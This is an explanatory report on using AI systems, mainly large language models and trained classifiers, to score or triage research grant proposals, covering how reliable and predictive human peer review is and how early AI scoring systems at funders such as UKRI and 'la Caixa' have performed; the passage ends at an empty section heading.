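# Should AI systems allocate scarce resources by judging people's proposals?

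## What it means to allocate resources by judging proposals

Many scarce resources go to whoever makes the best written case for them. Research grants are the main example. A researcher writes a proposal asking for money to carry out a planned project, experts score it, and the funder pays for the highest-scoring proposals until the budget runs out. UK Research and Innovation (UKRI), which oversees the British government's funding of academic research, assessed 28,866 applications for competitive grants in 2023-24, according to the National Audit Office's *UK Research and Innovation* (2025). Laboratories allocate time on large instruments in much the same way.

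An AI allocator is an AI system whose judgement of proposals decides, wholly or partly, who receives such a resource. The usual candidate is a large language model (LLM), an AI system trained on text that can read a proposal and write a score or a review. Funders are interested because expert reading time is short, with applications to twelve funders up 57 per cent between 2022 and 2025, according to the Research on Research Institute's *Could agentic AI topple grant-funding systems?*

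### From call to funding line

Imagine a funder with money for 100 grants. In its call for proposals, it explains what it wants to support and how it will judge, and it receives 500 proposals.

Staff first remove proposals that break the rules or fall outside the call. Some funders then use triage to remove more proposals before full review. In a 2023 interdisciplinary competition, for instance, UKRI (2023) sent each short outline to three reviewers, had senior reviewers look again where the scores diverged, and planned to invite no more than 300 applicants to the full stage.

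In the imagined competition, each of the 500 proposals goes to three reviewers, who score it against the published criteria. *Scoring Grant Applications with Large Language Models* (Thelwall, Pride and colleagues, 2026) covers 2,267 UKRI proposals that reviewers scored in whole numbers from 1 to 6. Reviewers do not normally compare a proposal with its rivals, according to UKRI's principles of assessment (2021), so one reviewer's 5 may mean the same as a harsher colleague's 4.

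The funder then drops the 200 proposals with the lowest average scores and passes the other 300 to a panel. Panel members see the reviewers' scores and comments, add their own preliminary scores, and meet to agree on a ranking. Panels at the AHRC, Britain's arts and humanities council, work from the reviews and the applicant's reply to them. UKRI panels also rank proposals without knowing how many will be funded. In this case the funding line falls after number 100, so number 101 gets nothing, however small the gap between them. BBSRC's *What happens after you submit your proposal* tells applicants for British bioscience grants that even an excellent proposal is not guaranteed funding.

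### What a score is a score of

A funder might want a score to measure three things: the quality of the argument on the page, the merit of the project, and the applicant's ability to deliver it. Official forms cover the last two. Reviewers for the US National Institutes of Health (NIH) give one score from 1 to 9 for the importance of the research and another for the rigour and feasibility of the methods, then check whether the team has sufficient expertise and resources. In the reviewer guide reproduced in Edge for Scholars' *Evaluating Applications Under NIH's Simplified Review Framework for Research Project Grants* (2025), the scored questions are "Should it be done?" and "Can it be done well?"

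The writing supplies most of the evidence for answering both questions, though neither is about the writing. The same guide tells reviewers to evaluate the application as it stands and not to improve or redesign it. This rule is sensible because reviewers who mentally repair weak proposals will probably do so more often for people they admire. But it also means that a good project gets a low score if it is badly explained.

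Funders who choose projects by judging proposals assume that better projects tend to get stronger proposals. Gross and Bergstrom (2019) model this assumption mathematically in *Contest models highlight inherent inefficiencies of scientific funding competitions*. A project has a scientific value *v*, which the funder wants but cannot observe. Its proposal has a strength *x*, which a panel can assess with some error. The work of preparing the proposal is *g*(*v*)*h*(*x*), where *h* rises with *x* and *g* falls with *v*. A stronger proposal therefore takes more work, but a better project is easier to write up well. In their main numerical example the work is *x*²/*v*, so a proposal of a given strength takes twice as much work for a project worth half as much. As a result, researchers with better projects find it worthwhile to write stronger proposals, and the ranking of proposals roughly follows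 the ranking of projects.

The argument depends on how the effort of polishing a proposal varies from one idea to another. Suppose writing software makes polishing equally easy for every idea. Then applicants in the model can be told apart only because those with better projects have more to gain from a grant. If polishing takes almost no effort, even that difference may barely show, because there is a limit to how polished a real proposal can be.

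An applicant's ability to deliver is even harder to judge from a proposal. Human panels can draw on what they know of a laboratory, which may help or mislead them, and some funders interview applicants. An AI allocator that receives only the proposal has to rely on the applicant's own account. This limit comes from the set-up rather than from AI itself, since a funder could also supply publication records or the results of earlier grants.

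### Four measures

Reliability is how closely repeated or independent judgements of the same proposal agree. If two panels each picked 100 winners from the same 500 proposals and their choices were unrelated, they would still share about 20 winners by chance. The overlap beyond 20 is a rough measure of reliability.

Highly reliable judgements can still be wrong, and copies of one AI model can agree closely while sharing a mistake. Sandström and Thelwall (2026), in *Can Large Language Models Evaluate Grant Proposal Quality?*, had several LLMs score old Swedish medical proposals. The models' overall scores correlated at 0.34 with each other on average and at 0.22 with the human reviewers' scores. Some of that gap may come from noise in the human scores, but it could also arise if the models shared preferences that the experts did not.

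Predictive validity is how closely scores given beforehand match how projects later turn out. Funders ought to care about it most, but it is difficult to measure because rejected projects often never happen. In *LLMs Can Assist with Proposal Selection at Large User Facilities*, Ding, Thomson and colleagues (2025) studied the Spallation Neutron Source, a US laboratory that allocates time on its neutron beams by judging proposals. They could compare rankings with later publications only for proposals that had won beam time. Outcomes are also an unfair test of any single decision. Thelwall and colleagues give the example of a reasonable idea for a vaccine that fails because of unexpected side effects.

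Rank correlation measures how similarly two judges order the same proposals, on a scale from -1 to 1, where 0 means no relation. If two judges rank five proposals, and the second reverses the first judge's top two and also the bottom two, they agree on the order of eight of the ten pairs. Kendall's tau, a common version of rank correlation, is the share of pairs they agree on minus the share they disagree on, which is 0.6 here. Spearman's rho, another version, uses the squared differences in rank and gives 0.8. Either suits a competition that funds the top-ranked proposals, because only the order matters. The LLMs that Thelwall and colleagues tested all gave higher average scores than the human reviewers did, which would be harmless if the order were right.

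If there are no ties, a Kendall correlation of tau means that the two judges agree on the order of a share (1 + tau)/2 of all pairs. For the best LLM in the UKRI study, tau against the reviewers' average scores was between 0.15 and 0.22. Given two proposals, that model would therefore prefer the same one as the reviewers 57 to 61 per cent of the time, compared with 50 per cent by chance. The model was mid-sized and could run offline in a secure environment, so this result is not an upper limit on what AI can do.

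A false negative is a proposal that the process rejects but should have advanced, and a false positive is one that it advances but should have rejected. At triage, false negatives are more serious because nobody looks at the rejected proposals again, whereas later reviewers can catch false positives with some extra reading.

*Recall, Risk, and Governance in Automated Proposal Screening for Research Funding* (Nagarajappa, Koley and colleagues, 2026) shows how an overall agreement rate can hide false negatives. It compared automated screening with a committee's decisions on 959 proposals to an Indian funding programme. An LLM with strict exclusion rules matched the committee on 72 per cent of proposals, but rejecting every proposal would have matched on 66 per cent. The LLM rejected 175 of the 323 proposals the committee had kept, while a simple keyword method rejected 68. The screening concerned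 fit with the programme's themes, not scientific quality, and a different model or prompt might do much better. Even so, anyone offering a triage tool should have to report the number of false negatives.

### How much the AI decides

"Using AI to allocate grants" can mean anything from checking page limits to choosing the winners. *Funding by Algorithm* (Newman-Griffis, Woods and colleagues, 2025), a handbook written with thirteen research funders, suggests that the line between administration, which staff do, and assessment of a project's content, which peers do, might still mark where AI use is legitimate. Funders mostly keep to that line. At meetings of more than 40 funder representatives in March 2026, DORA, an initiative for reforming research assessment, heard that most funders prohibit AI in scientific triage, while several use it for administrative matching, such as pairing proposals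 with assessors. The possible roles for AI are roughly as follows, and the arguments for and against differ for each.

- Eligibility checks. The AI looks for missing documents, ineligible applicants or proposals outside the call. Staff can verify most of this quickly. Fit with the call is already a matter of judgement, though, as the Indian results show.
- Triage. This saves the most expert time, because whole proposals disappear from the pile. It also produces the errors that are hardest to notice, which is why the Spanish foundation "la Caixa" has people check the proposals that its models mark for rejection.
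- One reviewer among several. Two humans can outvote a poor AI score. On the other hand, human quirks scatter across 500 proposals, while one model in the third chair applies the same quirk to all of them.
- Ranking. The AI orders the whole field and a panel approves or amends the list. Much then depends on whether the panel really reconsiders the proposals near the funding line or just signs.
- Final decision. No person judges the individual proposal. Thelwall and colleagues see possible room for this in exceptional cases, such as emergency funding, or grants so small that expert review would cost too much relative to the award.

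KMi's *SKM nets UKRI grant to put AI in the grant-review driving seat* describes a project to test LLMs in intermediate roles: triage tools, third reviewers, "meta-reviewers" that combine other people's opinions, and specialist scorers of single criteria such as originality. UKRI itself is moving cautiously. The measures it is introducing from October 2026 include a retrospective trial that will compare what AI would have concluded about past applications with the actual decisions. It is also testing triage by its own staff.

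### The case for an AI allocator, and the worries

The best argument for an AI allocator starts from how few proposals human reviewers can compare. At the neutron source, an expert handles up to nine proposals in a round, which allows 36 direct comparisons. A field of 500 contains 124,750 pairs. Even with three reviews per proposal, reviewers working at that load would compare fewer than 5 per cent of them, and the rest of the ranking would depend on the assumption that different people use the scale in the same way. An LLM can compare every pair under the same instructions. Ding and colleagues estimate that each comparison costs under half a cent, while an hour-long human review costs about $55. At those prices, reviewing all 500 proposals would take about $82,000 of reviewers' time, while comparing every pair would take about $570 of computing. Their proposals were only two pages long,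 and longer ones would cost more to process, but hardly enough to close the gap.

The other advantages are real but limited. An AI system can finish in hours, but the large time savings so far have not required one. When UKRI had applicants review each other's proposals, the wait from deadline to decision fell by 53 to 65 per cent, according to Times Higher Education's *UKRI to accelerate research grant funding decisions*. An LLM can process every page without tiring, though in the Swedish study the main model agreed more closely with reviewers when it had only titles and summaries than when it had the full text. An LLM also has no former students or rivals among the applicants, but it can still be biased.

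One of the three main worries about this approach is that an allocator that sees mainly the argument may reward eloquence. People can make the same mistake. In *The Rise of Large Language Models and the Direction and Impact*, Qian, Wen and colleagues (2026) studied federal grant proposals from two American universities. At NIH, under ordinary peer review, proposals with more signs of LLM-written text had a success rate about 4 percentage points higher. The study found no such link at the National Science Foundation, and the NIH correlation cannot show that the writing caused the higher success rate.

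One worry is conformity: a system trained on past work may favour proposals that resemble it. Newman-Griffis and colleagues warn that machine learning may penalise original ideas for this reason. Human panels can be just as conservative, but their members differ from one funder to the next, whereas different funders may well use the same AI model.

Applicants can also game the process by changing a proposal to raise its score without making the project better. They have always written for their judges, but no human panel would score fifty drafts of the same proposal. With an AI judge, applicants may be able to run a similar model themselves, score that many drafts overnight and submit the one with the highest score.

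### Other ways to share out the money

An AI allocator can be compared with human review of proposals, but also with schemes that rely less on proposals or do without them. Gross and Bergstrom discuss several such schemes, and governments already use block grants on a large scale.

- Lots: the funder draws winners at random, either from all applicants or, in a partial lottery, from proposals that pass a quality screen.
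- Track record: money goes to researchers for what they have already achieved, whatever they plan next.
- Equal shares: every active researcher in a field gets the same amount.
- Block grants: the state funds research organisations directly, as *Do funding sources complement or substitute?* defines the term, and they divide the money themselves.
- Prizes after the fact: the funder pays for good finished work, so researchers must find the means to do it first.

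## How far expert reviewers agree, and whether their scores predict results

Funders who consider an AI allocator will compare it with the human review they already have. Developers have little besides past reviewers' scores for training and checking a model. Both uses assume the scores are informative. Researchers know a fair amount about whether other experts would have given the same scores, because testing this only requires a second set of reviews. They know much less about whether high-scoring projects turn out better.

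### The same proposals, judged again

The classic test is *Chance and Consensus in Peer Review* (1981), for which Stephen Cole, Jonathan Cole and Gary Simon sent new reviewers 150 old proposals in chemical dynamics, economics and solid-state physics. The US National Science Foundation had funded half of them and rejected the rest. The funding decision changed for 25 per cent of the proposals, according to the summary in *Funding grant proposals for scientific research* (Graves, Barnett and Clarke, 2011). Tossing a coin would have changed about 50 per cent, so the reviewers were roughly halfway between perfect repeatability and pure chance.

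Graves and colleagues tested how much the choice of panel members affected which proposals won funding. They used the scores for 2,705 proposals to Australia's National Health and Medical Research Council in 2009, which came from 45 panels of seven to 13 members. For each proposal, they drew a new set of scores at random from those its panel had given, allowing repeats, to simulate a panel with slightly different members. They then ranked the proposals again, and repeated the process many times. Nine per cent of proposals stayed above the funding line in every run, 61 per cent stayed below it, and the other 29 per cent won in some runs and lost in others. Of the 620 proposals that had actually won grants, 59 per cent lost in at least one run. In the least consistent panel, one proposal's rank ranged from fifth best to worst.

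The 29 per cent overstates how many proposals were real toss-ups, because it includes some that won in nearly every run and others that almost never did. On the other hand, members of one panel hear the same discussion and tend to follow the colleagues assigned to present each proposal, which makes their scores more alike. Graves and colleagues expected that two separate panels would differ more than their reruns did.

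### Merit plus noise

Statisticians describe this kind of disagreement with a simple model, which Erosheva, Martinková and Lee (2021), in *When zero may not be zero*, write out for grant review. The score that one reviewer gives one proposal is

score = overall average + merit + noise

where merit belongs to the proposal and noise is whatever pushed this reviewer's score up or down, such as a dislike of the method or a hurried reading. If merit varies across proposals with variance *V*, and noise has variance *N*, then the reliability of a single review is *r* = *V*/(*V* + *N*). In this model *r* is also the correlation to expect between two reviewers' scores, so anyone with pairs of reviews can estimate it.

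The term "merit" overstates what the model measures, which is the average score a proposal would get from an unlimited number of reviewers like these. If they all underrate an idea, their shared error appears in the model as low merit rather than noise.

Averaging *k* independent reviews leaves *V* alone and divides *N* by *k*. The reliability of the average is therefore *V*/(*V* + *N*/*k*). Rewriting that in terms of *r* gives the Spearman-Brown formula:

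*R* = *kr* / (1 + (*k* − 1)*r*)

In Thelwall and colleagues' data, the scores of two UKRI reviewers correlated at 0.24 on average. For the average of three such reviewers' scores, *R* is 0.72/1.48, or about 0.49. If scores follow a bell curve, two separate trios of reviewers in the imagined competition with 500 proposals and 100 grants would agree on about 43 of the 100 winners, compared with 20 by chance.

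To reach a reliability of 0.8, the funder would need 13 reviewers per proposal (*k* = 0.8(1 − *r*)/(0.2*r*) = 12.7, rounded up), or 6,500 reviews instead of 1,500. Even then, two such groups of 13 would agree on only about 65 of the 100 winners.

The figure of 0.24 is typical. In a 2019 working paper, *Peer-review of grant proposals*, Jerrim examined 15,000 reviews of 4,000 British social science proposals and found a correlation of only 0.2 between reviewers' scores. Applicants had nominated some of these reviewers. Their scores were overly generous and did not correlate with those of independent reviewers, yet a good review from a nominated reviewer was associated with a much better chance of funding.

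The largest recent study, *Why do reviewers disagree?* (Hesselberg, Ulleberg and colleagues, 2026), comes from Norway and uses 134,991 reviews from four funders, with an analysis plan fixed in advance. The reliability of a single review ranged from 0.18 to 0.29 across the funders. Averaging the scores of the three to five reviewers that each proposal typically had raised the reliability to between 0.50 and 0.65.

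More reviewers would make decisions more dependable, and reviewing costs far less than applying. Graves and colleagues put the cost of the Australian round at A$47.9 million, of which applicants bore 85 per cent and reviewers 9 per cent. They estimated that larger panels would cost about A$18,500 for each extra decision that became dependable, or 3 per cent of an average grant. Finding the extra reviewers would be harder than paying for them. On these figures, an AI allocator that replaced every reviewer would cut the total cost by less than a tenth, unless it also let applicants write less.

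Not every study finds a benefit from extra reviewers. Sorrell, McArdle and colleagues (2018), in *Influence of external peer reviewer scores for funding applications*, detected no improvement beyond four reviewers in how well scores predicted the funding board's decisions. But a board may ignore reviews after the fourth even though a fifth would make the average score more accurate.

The Norwegian data suggest that an AI allocator would not remove much of the noise just by holding everyone to the same standard. When Hesselberg and colleagues adjusted the scores for each reviewer's general harshness or leniency, disagreement fell by only about 1.5 per cent. Most of the disagreement came from particular reviewers reacting differently to particular proposals. This also makes reviewer training look less promising. Hesselberg and colleagues cite a recent review of ten controlled trials that found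 no clear evidence of a training method that works.

### What panel discussion adds

To test whether discussion resolves such differences, Mikael Fogelholm and colleagues had two panels assess the same 65 medical proposals for *Panel Discussion Does Not Improve Reliability of Peer Review for Medical Research Grant Proposals* (2012). The panels' scores after discussion matched each other no better than the averages of the reviewers' earlier scores did. Guthrie, Ghiga and Wooding (2017), in *What do we know about grant peer review in the health sciences?*, report the study's level of agreement as around 0.23.

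Panel members might overestimate how far reviewers agree, because discussion can bring the members of one panel together while separate panels still disagree. In *Low agreement among reviewers evaluating the same NIH grant applications*, Pier, Brauer and colleagues (2018) recreated the NIH process with 43 reviewers and 25 real proposals. The project also ran four mock panel meetings, described in Carnes and Pier's *Studying NIH Grant Peer Review* (2017). Before discussion, agreement among individual reviewers was 0.08 on Krippendorff's alpha, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is what chance would produce. After discussion, agreement rose to 0.67 within panels but was −0.05 between panels.

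Each panel reached a shared view through discussion, but these views differed between panels, so agreement within one panel is very little evidence that another would agree with it. Some of the discussion was about the scoring scale, with members questioning whether a colleague's comments matched the score given. Panels that spent longer on this converged more, though with only four panels that pattern is weak evidence.

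### Agreement is weakest among the best proposals

Pier and colleagues' most quoted result is that reviewers of the same proposal showed no agreement. The estimated reliability was zero, with a 95 per cent confidence interval up to 0.14. Some people have taken this as proof that peer review is arbitrary.

But all 25 proposals had won NIH money, either at once or after revision. Erosheva and colleagues explain that looking only at good proposals shrinks *V*, the spread in merit, but leaves *N* unchanged. The ratio *V*/(*V* + *N*) then heads towards zero, even if the reviewers judge as well as ever. In a sample of 2,076 NIH proposals covering the full range of quality, the same calculation gave 0.34 for one reviewer and 0.61 for the average of three. When they kept only roughly the better-scoring two-thirds of the sample, the estimate fell to zero. This probably exaggerates the effect, because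 they selected the proposals using the same noisy scores whose agreement they then measured.

This is good evidence that reviewers do better than chance, but it is little help to a funder who can pay for only one proposal in five, because the funding line falls among the good ones. Gallo, Sullivan and Glisson (2016), in *The Influence of Peer Reviewer Expertise on the Evaluation of Research Funding Applications*, measured how often pairs of reviewers put a proposal on the same side of a hypothetical funding threshold. The pairs agreed on 81 to 82 per cent of the weaker proposals but on only 33 to 35 per cent of the top-scoring ones. Chance explains some of that gap, because when most scores miss the threshold, two reviewers' scores will often both miss it by coincidence. But the pattern fits the NIH results, in which reviewers also distinguished among weak proposals better than among strong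 ones.

In *How many reviewers are required to obtain reliable evaluations*, Forscher, Cox and colleagues (2019) had 412 scientists, a much larger pool than most studies can use, score 48 NIH proposals, with about 26 reviewers per proposal. NIH had funded half of the proposals on first submission and the other half only after rejection and revision, so the set included some middling work but few hopeless proposals. With three reviewers, the overall score had a reliability of 0.2, and reaching 0.5 would have taken 12 reviewers.

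Pina, Hren and Marušić (2015), in *Peer Review Evaluation Process of Marie Curie Actions*, found that reviewers of proposals to a large European fellowship scheme mostly gave very similar scores, and suggested that this was partly because the proposals were of high quality. But similar scores are not necessarily reliable. If every reviewer gives every proposal between 85 and 95 out of 100, their scores will always be close and will do little to show which proposals are better. At one of the Norwegian funders, reviewers' scores were the closest together of the four funders but the least reliable, because the proposals' scores were so bunched that even small disagreements could reorder them.

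The table compares the main estimates. The last two columns are calculated with the Spearman-Brown formula, and the single-review figure for Forscher and colleagues comes from applying the formula in reverse to their own figure.

| Study | Proposals | One review | Average of three | Reviewers for 0.8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Forscher and colleagues | 48 NIH proposals, few of them weak | 0.08 | 0.20 | 48 |
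| Jerrim | 4,000 in British social science | 0.20 | 0.43 | 16 |
| Hesselberg and colleagues | Four Norwegian funders | 0.18 to 0.29 | 0.40 to 0.55 | 10 to 19 |
| Erosheva and colleagues | 2,076 NIH proposals, full range | 0.34 | 0.61 | 8 |

Erosheva and colleagues call agreement of 0.61 good, while Hesselberg and colleagues reserve the word for 0.75 and above. By either standard, human reviewers are reasonably good at setting aside weak proposals but poor at choosing winners among strong ones, so they are harder for an AI allocator to match at triage than near the funding line.

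### Is disagreement useful?

Low agreement between reviewers may not be a problem. Steven Hill argues that their differences are a potential strength, and that there would be little point in inviting several reviews if everyone expected them to match. For example, a statistician may mark a proposal down for its small sample while a biologist admires the hypothesis. Both could be right, and the funder benefits from hearing both views.

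Reviewers do not agree much better when they all answer the same narrow question, as they should if this explained most of the disagreement. The reviewers whom Forscher and colleagues studied also scored each proposal on separate criteria. Reaching a reliability of 0.5 on significance alone would have taken 17 to 21 reviewers, more than for the overall score. They agreed best about the investigator, possibly because publications and past grants are easy to count. Reviewers who all follow the same easy rule will agree well whether or not the rule is any good.

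Some of the evidence favours Hill. Hesselberg and colleagues found that hand-picked specialists disagreed about 15 per cent more than general panel members, the opposite of what the researchers had expected. Specialists may notice more of the points on which informed people differ. They may also be given the more complicated proposals. Reviewers with in-depth roles, who put more time into each proposal, disagreed about 6 per cent less.

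A panel can have diverse members and still make stable decisions. If every panel contained a statistician and a biologist, each proposal would face the same mix of views, and a second panel should reach roughly the same result. The mock NIH panels did not agree this closely, although their proposals were unusually similar in quality. Hesselberg and colleagues compare the problem to taking someone's temperature twice within a minute. A difference of 0.3 degrees is tolerable, but no explanation would make a difference of 3 degrees acceptable.

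Disagreement among reviewers might also be a sign that a project is risky but could produce important results. *Do funding applications where peer reviewers disagree have higher citations?* (2018) tested this on 227 grants from 2,063 proposals that the American Institute of Biological Sciences had reviewed. Grants with better average scores received more citations, but those with wider disagreement did not. The test was weak because the funder chose proposals by their average scores. A proposal that half the panel loved and half hated would rarely have been funded, so the most interesting cases were probably missing.

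Funders make poor use of disagreement between reviewers, because an average score discards the reasons for it. In the British social science data, Jerrim found that a single negative review cut the chance of funding from around 55 per cent to around 25 per cent, even for proposals that the other reviewers had rated highly. That drop makes sense if the critic has spotted a fatal flaw, but not if the critic simply belongs to a rival school, and only somebody who reads the review can tell which. Hill's argument therefore supports reading reviews closely more than it supports ranking proposals by their average scores.

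### Do better scores go with better results?

Reviewers could disagree a good deal and still, on average, favour the projects that later succeed. The best-known evidence that their scores predict success is Li and Agha's *Big Names or Big Ideas* (2015), which followed more than 130,000 NIH project grants awarded between 1980 and 2008. Grants with scores one standard deviation worse had, on average, 15 per cent fewer citations, 7 per cent fewer publications and 14 per cent fewer follow-on patents.

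Scores still predicted success when Li and Agha compared applicants with similar publication records, grant histories, institutions and career stages. They made this comparison to check whether scores predicted success only because panels recognised successful people. In slides summarising the work, COSSA (2015), an association of American social science organisations, says that the scores carry information "not available elsewhere". If so, the panels were learning something from the proposals that a formula based on applicants' CVs would have missed.

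Fang, Bowen and Casadevall (2016) re-examined the same data in *NIH peer review percentile scores are poorly predictive of grant productivity*. Among the 102,740 grants with percentile scores of 20 or better, where lower is better, they found that scores were poor at separating the more productive grants from the less productive. An earlier NIH study of 1,492 grants from its heart, lung and blood institute had found no correlation between scores and later publications or citations. Fang and colleagues argue that expert reviewers cannot accurately predict productivity once they have established that a proposal is sound.

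Both findings can be true, because an average difference can be real but tiny compared with the variation between individual grants. The mean grant in Li and Agha's data led to papers with 291 citations, the median grant to papers with only 116, and the standard deviation was 574, according to a passage that the blog Nintil quotes. Fifteen per cent of the mean is about 44 citations, which is very little help in guessing which of two grants will do better when results vary by hundreds. Across tens of thousands of grants, though, 15 per cent more citations means a lot more research that other scientists found worth using.

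Restricting the comparison to the top 20 percentiles makes prediction harder still. Scores in that band lie close together, so the expected differences in results are smaller (the shrinking *V* again), while luck affects research as much as ever. Li and Agha's result bears on whether a funder should use expert review at all. Fang and colleagues' result bears on whether it should take the difference between the 12th and the 15th percentile seriously, and most arguments about individual grants concern differences that small.

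### The projects that never happened

Neither analysis includes proposals that NIH turned down. Any rejected project that still went ahead did so later, with other money or in a different form. Rejected proposals are also hard to obtain. Erosheva and colleagues note that US agencies have invoked exemptions from freedom-of-information law to withhold details about unsuccessful applicants.

A made-up example shows how much this can hide. In the noise model, an average score with a reliability of 0.49 correlates with merit at 0.70, the square root of 0.49. Suppose that merit correlates with citations at 0.3, since much else affects citations. Scores would then correlate with citations at 0.21 across all applicants. If the funder pays for the top-scoring fifth and researchers can study only those, the correlation they see drops to about 0.10. A correlation that low in data on funded grants could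 come from a review process that does a decent job on the whole field or from one that is almost worthless.

The low-scoring grants in the data are not typical low scorers, because when a funder makes an exception for a proposal with a poor score, somebody has usually seen something in it that the reviewers missed. Comparing winners with rejected applicants would not settle whether scores predict results either, because funding itself helps researchers publish. A rejected applicant who publishes less may have had a worse idea or just a smaller laboratory. When reviewers wrongly reject a good proposal, there is no record of what the project would have achieved.

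Even with complete records, researchers would have to decide which results to measure. Citations are convenient, but Lindner and Nakamura (2015), in *Examining the Predictive Validity of NIH Peer Review Scores*, questioned whether a correlation with citations could validate the scores at all. The COSSA slides list other measures, including patents, clinical trials and the years of healthy life that new treatments save. They also raise the possibility that good review means giving the best scores to good projects that nobody else would fund. A panel could do well by one of these standards and badly by another, and there is no accepted set of correct scores to settle which standard to use.

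Because there are no correct scores to test against, people usually test an AI allocator by comparing it with the experts. With reviewers as noisy as UKRI's, even a perfect judge of merit would correlate at only 0.49 with a single reviewer and 0.70 with the average of three. A model that falls below those figures may be worse than the reviewers, or it may be right in some of the cases where they are wrong. Training a model on thousands of past scores tends to cancel out the noise, but the model will also learn any mistakes the reviewers shared, as if they were part of what makes a good proposal. To find such mistakes, a funder would have to pay for some projects that its reviewers ranked low and see how they turn out.

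## How AI systems score proposals, and how well

Developers have built AI systems that score proposals in two main ways. Some train a model on past proposals and reviewers' scores, so that it learns what low-scoring proposals tend to look like. Others give a general-purpose LLM the funder's criteria and ask it for a score, without showing it any past decisions.

### Training a classifier on past scores

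The "la Caixa" Foundation uses AI to sift applications to its main health research programme, which receives 500 to 700 a year and funds roughly one in 20. *AI-assisted prescreening of biomedical research proposals* (Carbonell Cortés, Parra-Rojas and colleagues, 2024) describes the system, which uses three small language models pretrained on biomedical text as classifiers. Each model reads a proposal and estimates which of three classes it belongs in.

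To train the three models, the developers took the full text of proposals from earlier rounds, without personal or institutional details, and sorted the proposals into classes by their peer review scores, on a scale from 1 to 8. For the 2023 round, proposals that scored below 5.54 went in the bottom class and those above 6.19 in the top class. The system flags a new proposal only if all three models independently place it in the bottom class. Two people who have served on the programme's selection committees then read the flagged proposal. If either has a reasonable doubt about rejecting it, the proposal goes to peer review with the rest.

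Agreement among the three models is weaker evidence than agreement among independent models would be, because all three learned from the same scores and two are versions of the same model. In a 2022 trial, the models flagged an average of about 30 per cent of the 546 proposals. Three independent models flagging at that rate would all have flagged the same proposal about 15 times, but these did so 116 times. Much of that overlap probably reflects real weaknesses in the proposals, but shared errors would also produce it.

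The table shows what happened in three rounds. The 2025 figures come from Briefly's *When AI rejects your grant proposal*, a digest of a report in the journal Nature.

| Round | Applications | Flagged by all three models | Rescued by people | Rejected at triage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2022 (trial only) | 546 | 116 | 30 | 86 |
| 2023 | 493 | 98 | 35 | 63 |
| 2025 | 714 | 122 | 46 | 76 |

The 2022 trial is the most informative, because the foundation ran the system in the background while every proposal went through normal review. One of the 86 proposals that the triage would have rejected won funding. At a success rate of 5 to 7 per cent, rejecting 86 proposals at random would have removed four to six winners, so the triage did better than chance, although the sample is too small to show by how much. The winner it would have rejected looked unlike the programme's usual winners, and peer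 reviewers had given it mixed reviews because its impact seemed too local.

Both human checkers had agreed to reject that proposal. The foundation had also mixed in 13 proposals that the AI had not flagged, and the checkers mistakenly rejected one that went on to win funding.

The rescued proposals are further evidence that flagged proposals are less likely to succeed. People rescued 65 flagged proposals in 2022 and 2023, and only one reached the interview stage. About 80 proposals reach that stage each year, so about ten of 65 ordinary proposals would have reached it.

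Since the system went live, the proposals it rejects no longer get a full review, so the foundation cannot tell how many of them would have won funding. Retraining could make this worse, because Carbonell Cortés and colleagues expect future training data to count proposals rejected at triage as examples of the bottom class, though no peer reviewer scored them. A good proposal that the system wrongly rejects would then train next year's models to rate similar proposals as bad. Sending a small random sample of the rejected proposals to peer review would help with both problems and cost little.

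The savings so far are modest. Three experts review each proposal in full, according to *Can Large Language Models Evaluate Grant Proposal Quality?*, so the 76 rejections in 2025 spared reviewers about 228 full reviews but required 244 quick checks. A funder can save more by skipping the checks, but applicants may not accept it. CRANE, which ran a UKRI-funded cybersecurity call, used AI to remove half of the applications before anyone had read them, then agreed after a backlash to look again at every application (Times Higher Education, *AI-only research grant rejection in UKRI-funded call sparks alarm*, 2026, and its follow-up report).

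### Prompting an LLM with the funder's criteria

An LLM can score proposals from the written criteria alone, whereas a trained classifier needs hundreds of old proposals with scores, which a new programme does not have. In the UKRI study, Thelwall and colleagues took the criteria from UKRI's website, told the LLM to act as an expert reviewer, and gave it the sections of each proposal that set out the project's vision and approach. They asked for a score using each combination of five slightly different wordings of the request and two versions of the instructions, then averaged the ten scores.

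Averaging scores from several runs helps because an LLM chooses its words partly at random, so it may score the same proposal differently the next time. Averaging also breaks ties, which matters because an LLM's scores can be close together. In one of the engineering competitions, the best LLM's average scores had a standard deviation of 0.29 points, compared with 0.82 for the human scores. If nearly every proposal gets a 4 or a 5, a single run leaves hundreds tied. Over five runs, a proposal that gets four 4s and a 5 averages 4.2, slightly ahead of one that gets a 4 every time. Going from five runs to ten raised the correlation with the reviewers' average from 0.24 to 0.26.

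Other developers have split the task into smaller pieces. Thorne, James and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating LLM-Based Grant Proposal Review via Structured Perturbations*, compared three arrangements on six proposals from one computer science department:

- A single pass, in which the LLM read the whole application at once. The input often exceeded 30,000 tokens (words or pieces of words).
- Section by section, in which it reviewed four groups of related sections separately.
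- A council of five personas, including a cost analyst and a methodological sceptic. Each persona wrote a review and ranked the others' reviews, and a "chair" combined them.

When each arrangement was run repeatedly, differences between the proposals, rather than between runs, accounted for 50% of the variation in scores for section-by-section review, 14% for the single pass and 11% for the council. The council's scores were the least repeatable, even though it used the most computing.

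This kind of noise is easy to reduce by averaging repeated runs. By the Spearman-Brown formula, the average of ten single passes would have a reliability of about 0.62, and the average of two section-by-section reviews about 0.67. But averaging doesn't reduce a preference that the model shows in every run.

*SAGE* (Varapaev, Chetvergov and colleagues, 2026) describes a system for reviewing applications from nonprofit organisations that takes splitting much further. The system breaks a foundation's 8 criteria into 228 small checks, such as whether the budget matches the planned activities. For each check, the LLM must give a score and cite evidence in the application, or state that the evidence is missing. The software then combines the scores into a weighted average for each criterion. A reviewer who doubts a low score for the budget can see which check caused it and overrule that check.

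Stanford Impact Labs' *Responsible AI to Accelerate Research Funding* describes a tournament. Stanford Impact Labs, which funds research on social problems, receives just over 70 short proposals a year. Several AI agents first write background analyses of each one, including a literature review. Another agent then compares proposals two at a time and explains which is stronger. More than a thousand of these matches feed into Elo ratings, the system that chess players use. If two proposals have ratings *A* and *B*, the usual formula for the chance that the first one wins is

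*E* = 1 / (1 + 10^((*B* − *A*)/400))

After the match, the first proposal's rating changes by a constant times (result − *E*), where the result is 1 for a win and 0 for a loss. Beating a higher-rated proposal therefore earns more points than beating a lower-rated one. With over a thousand matches among about 70 proposals, each proposal is in nearly 30 matches, which is enough to rank them all without comparing every pair. The exercise took two days and cost about $200, compared with about $3,000 for the usual first round of human review.

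### How an LLM compares with one reviewer

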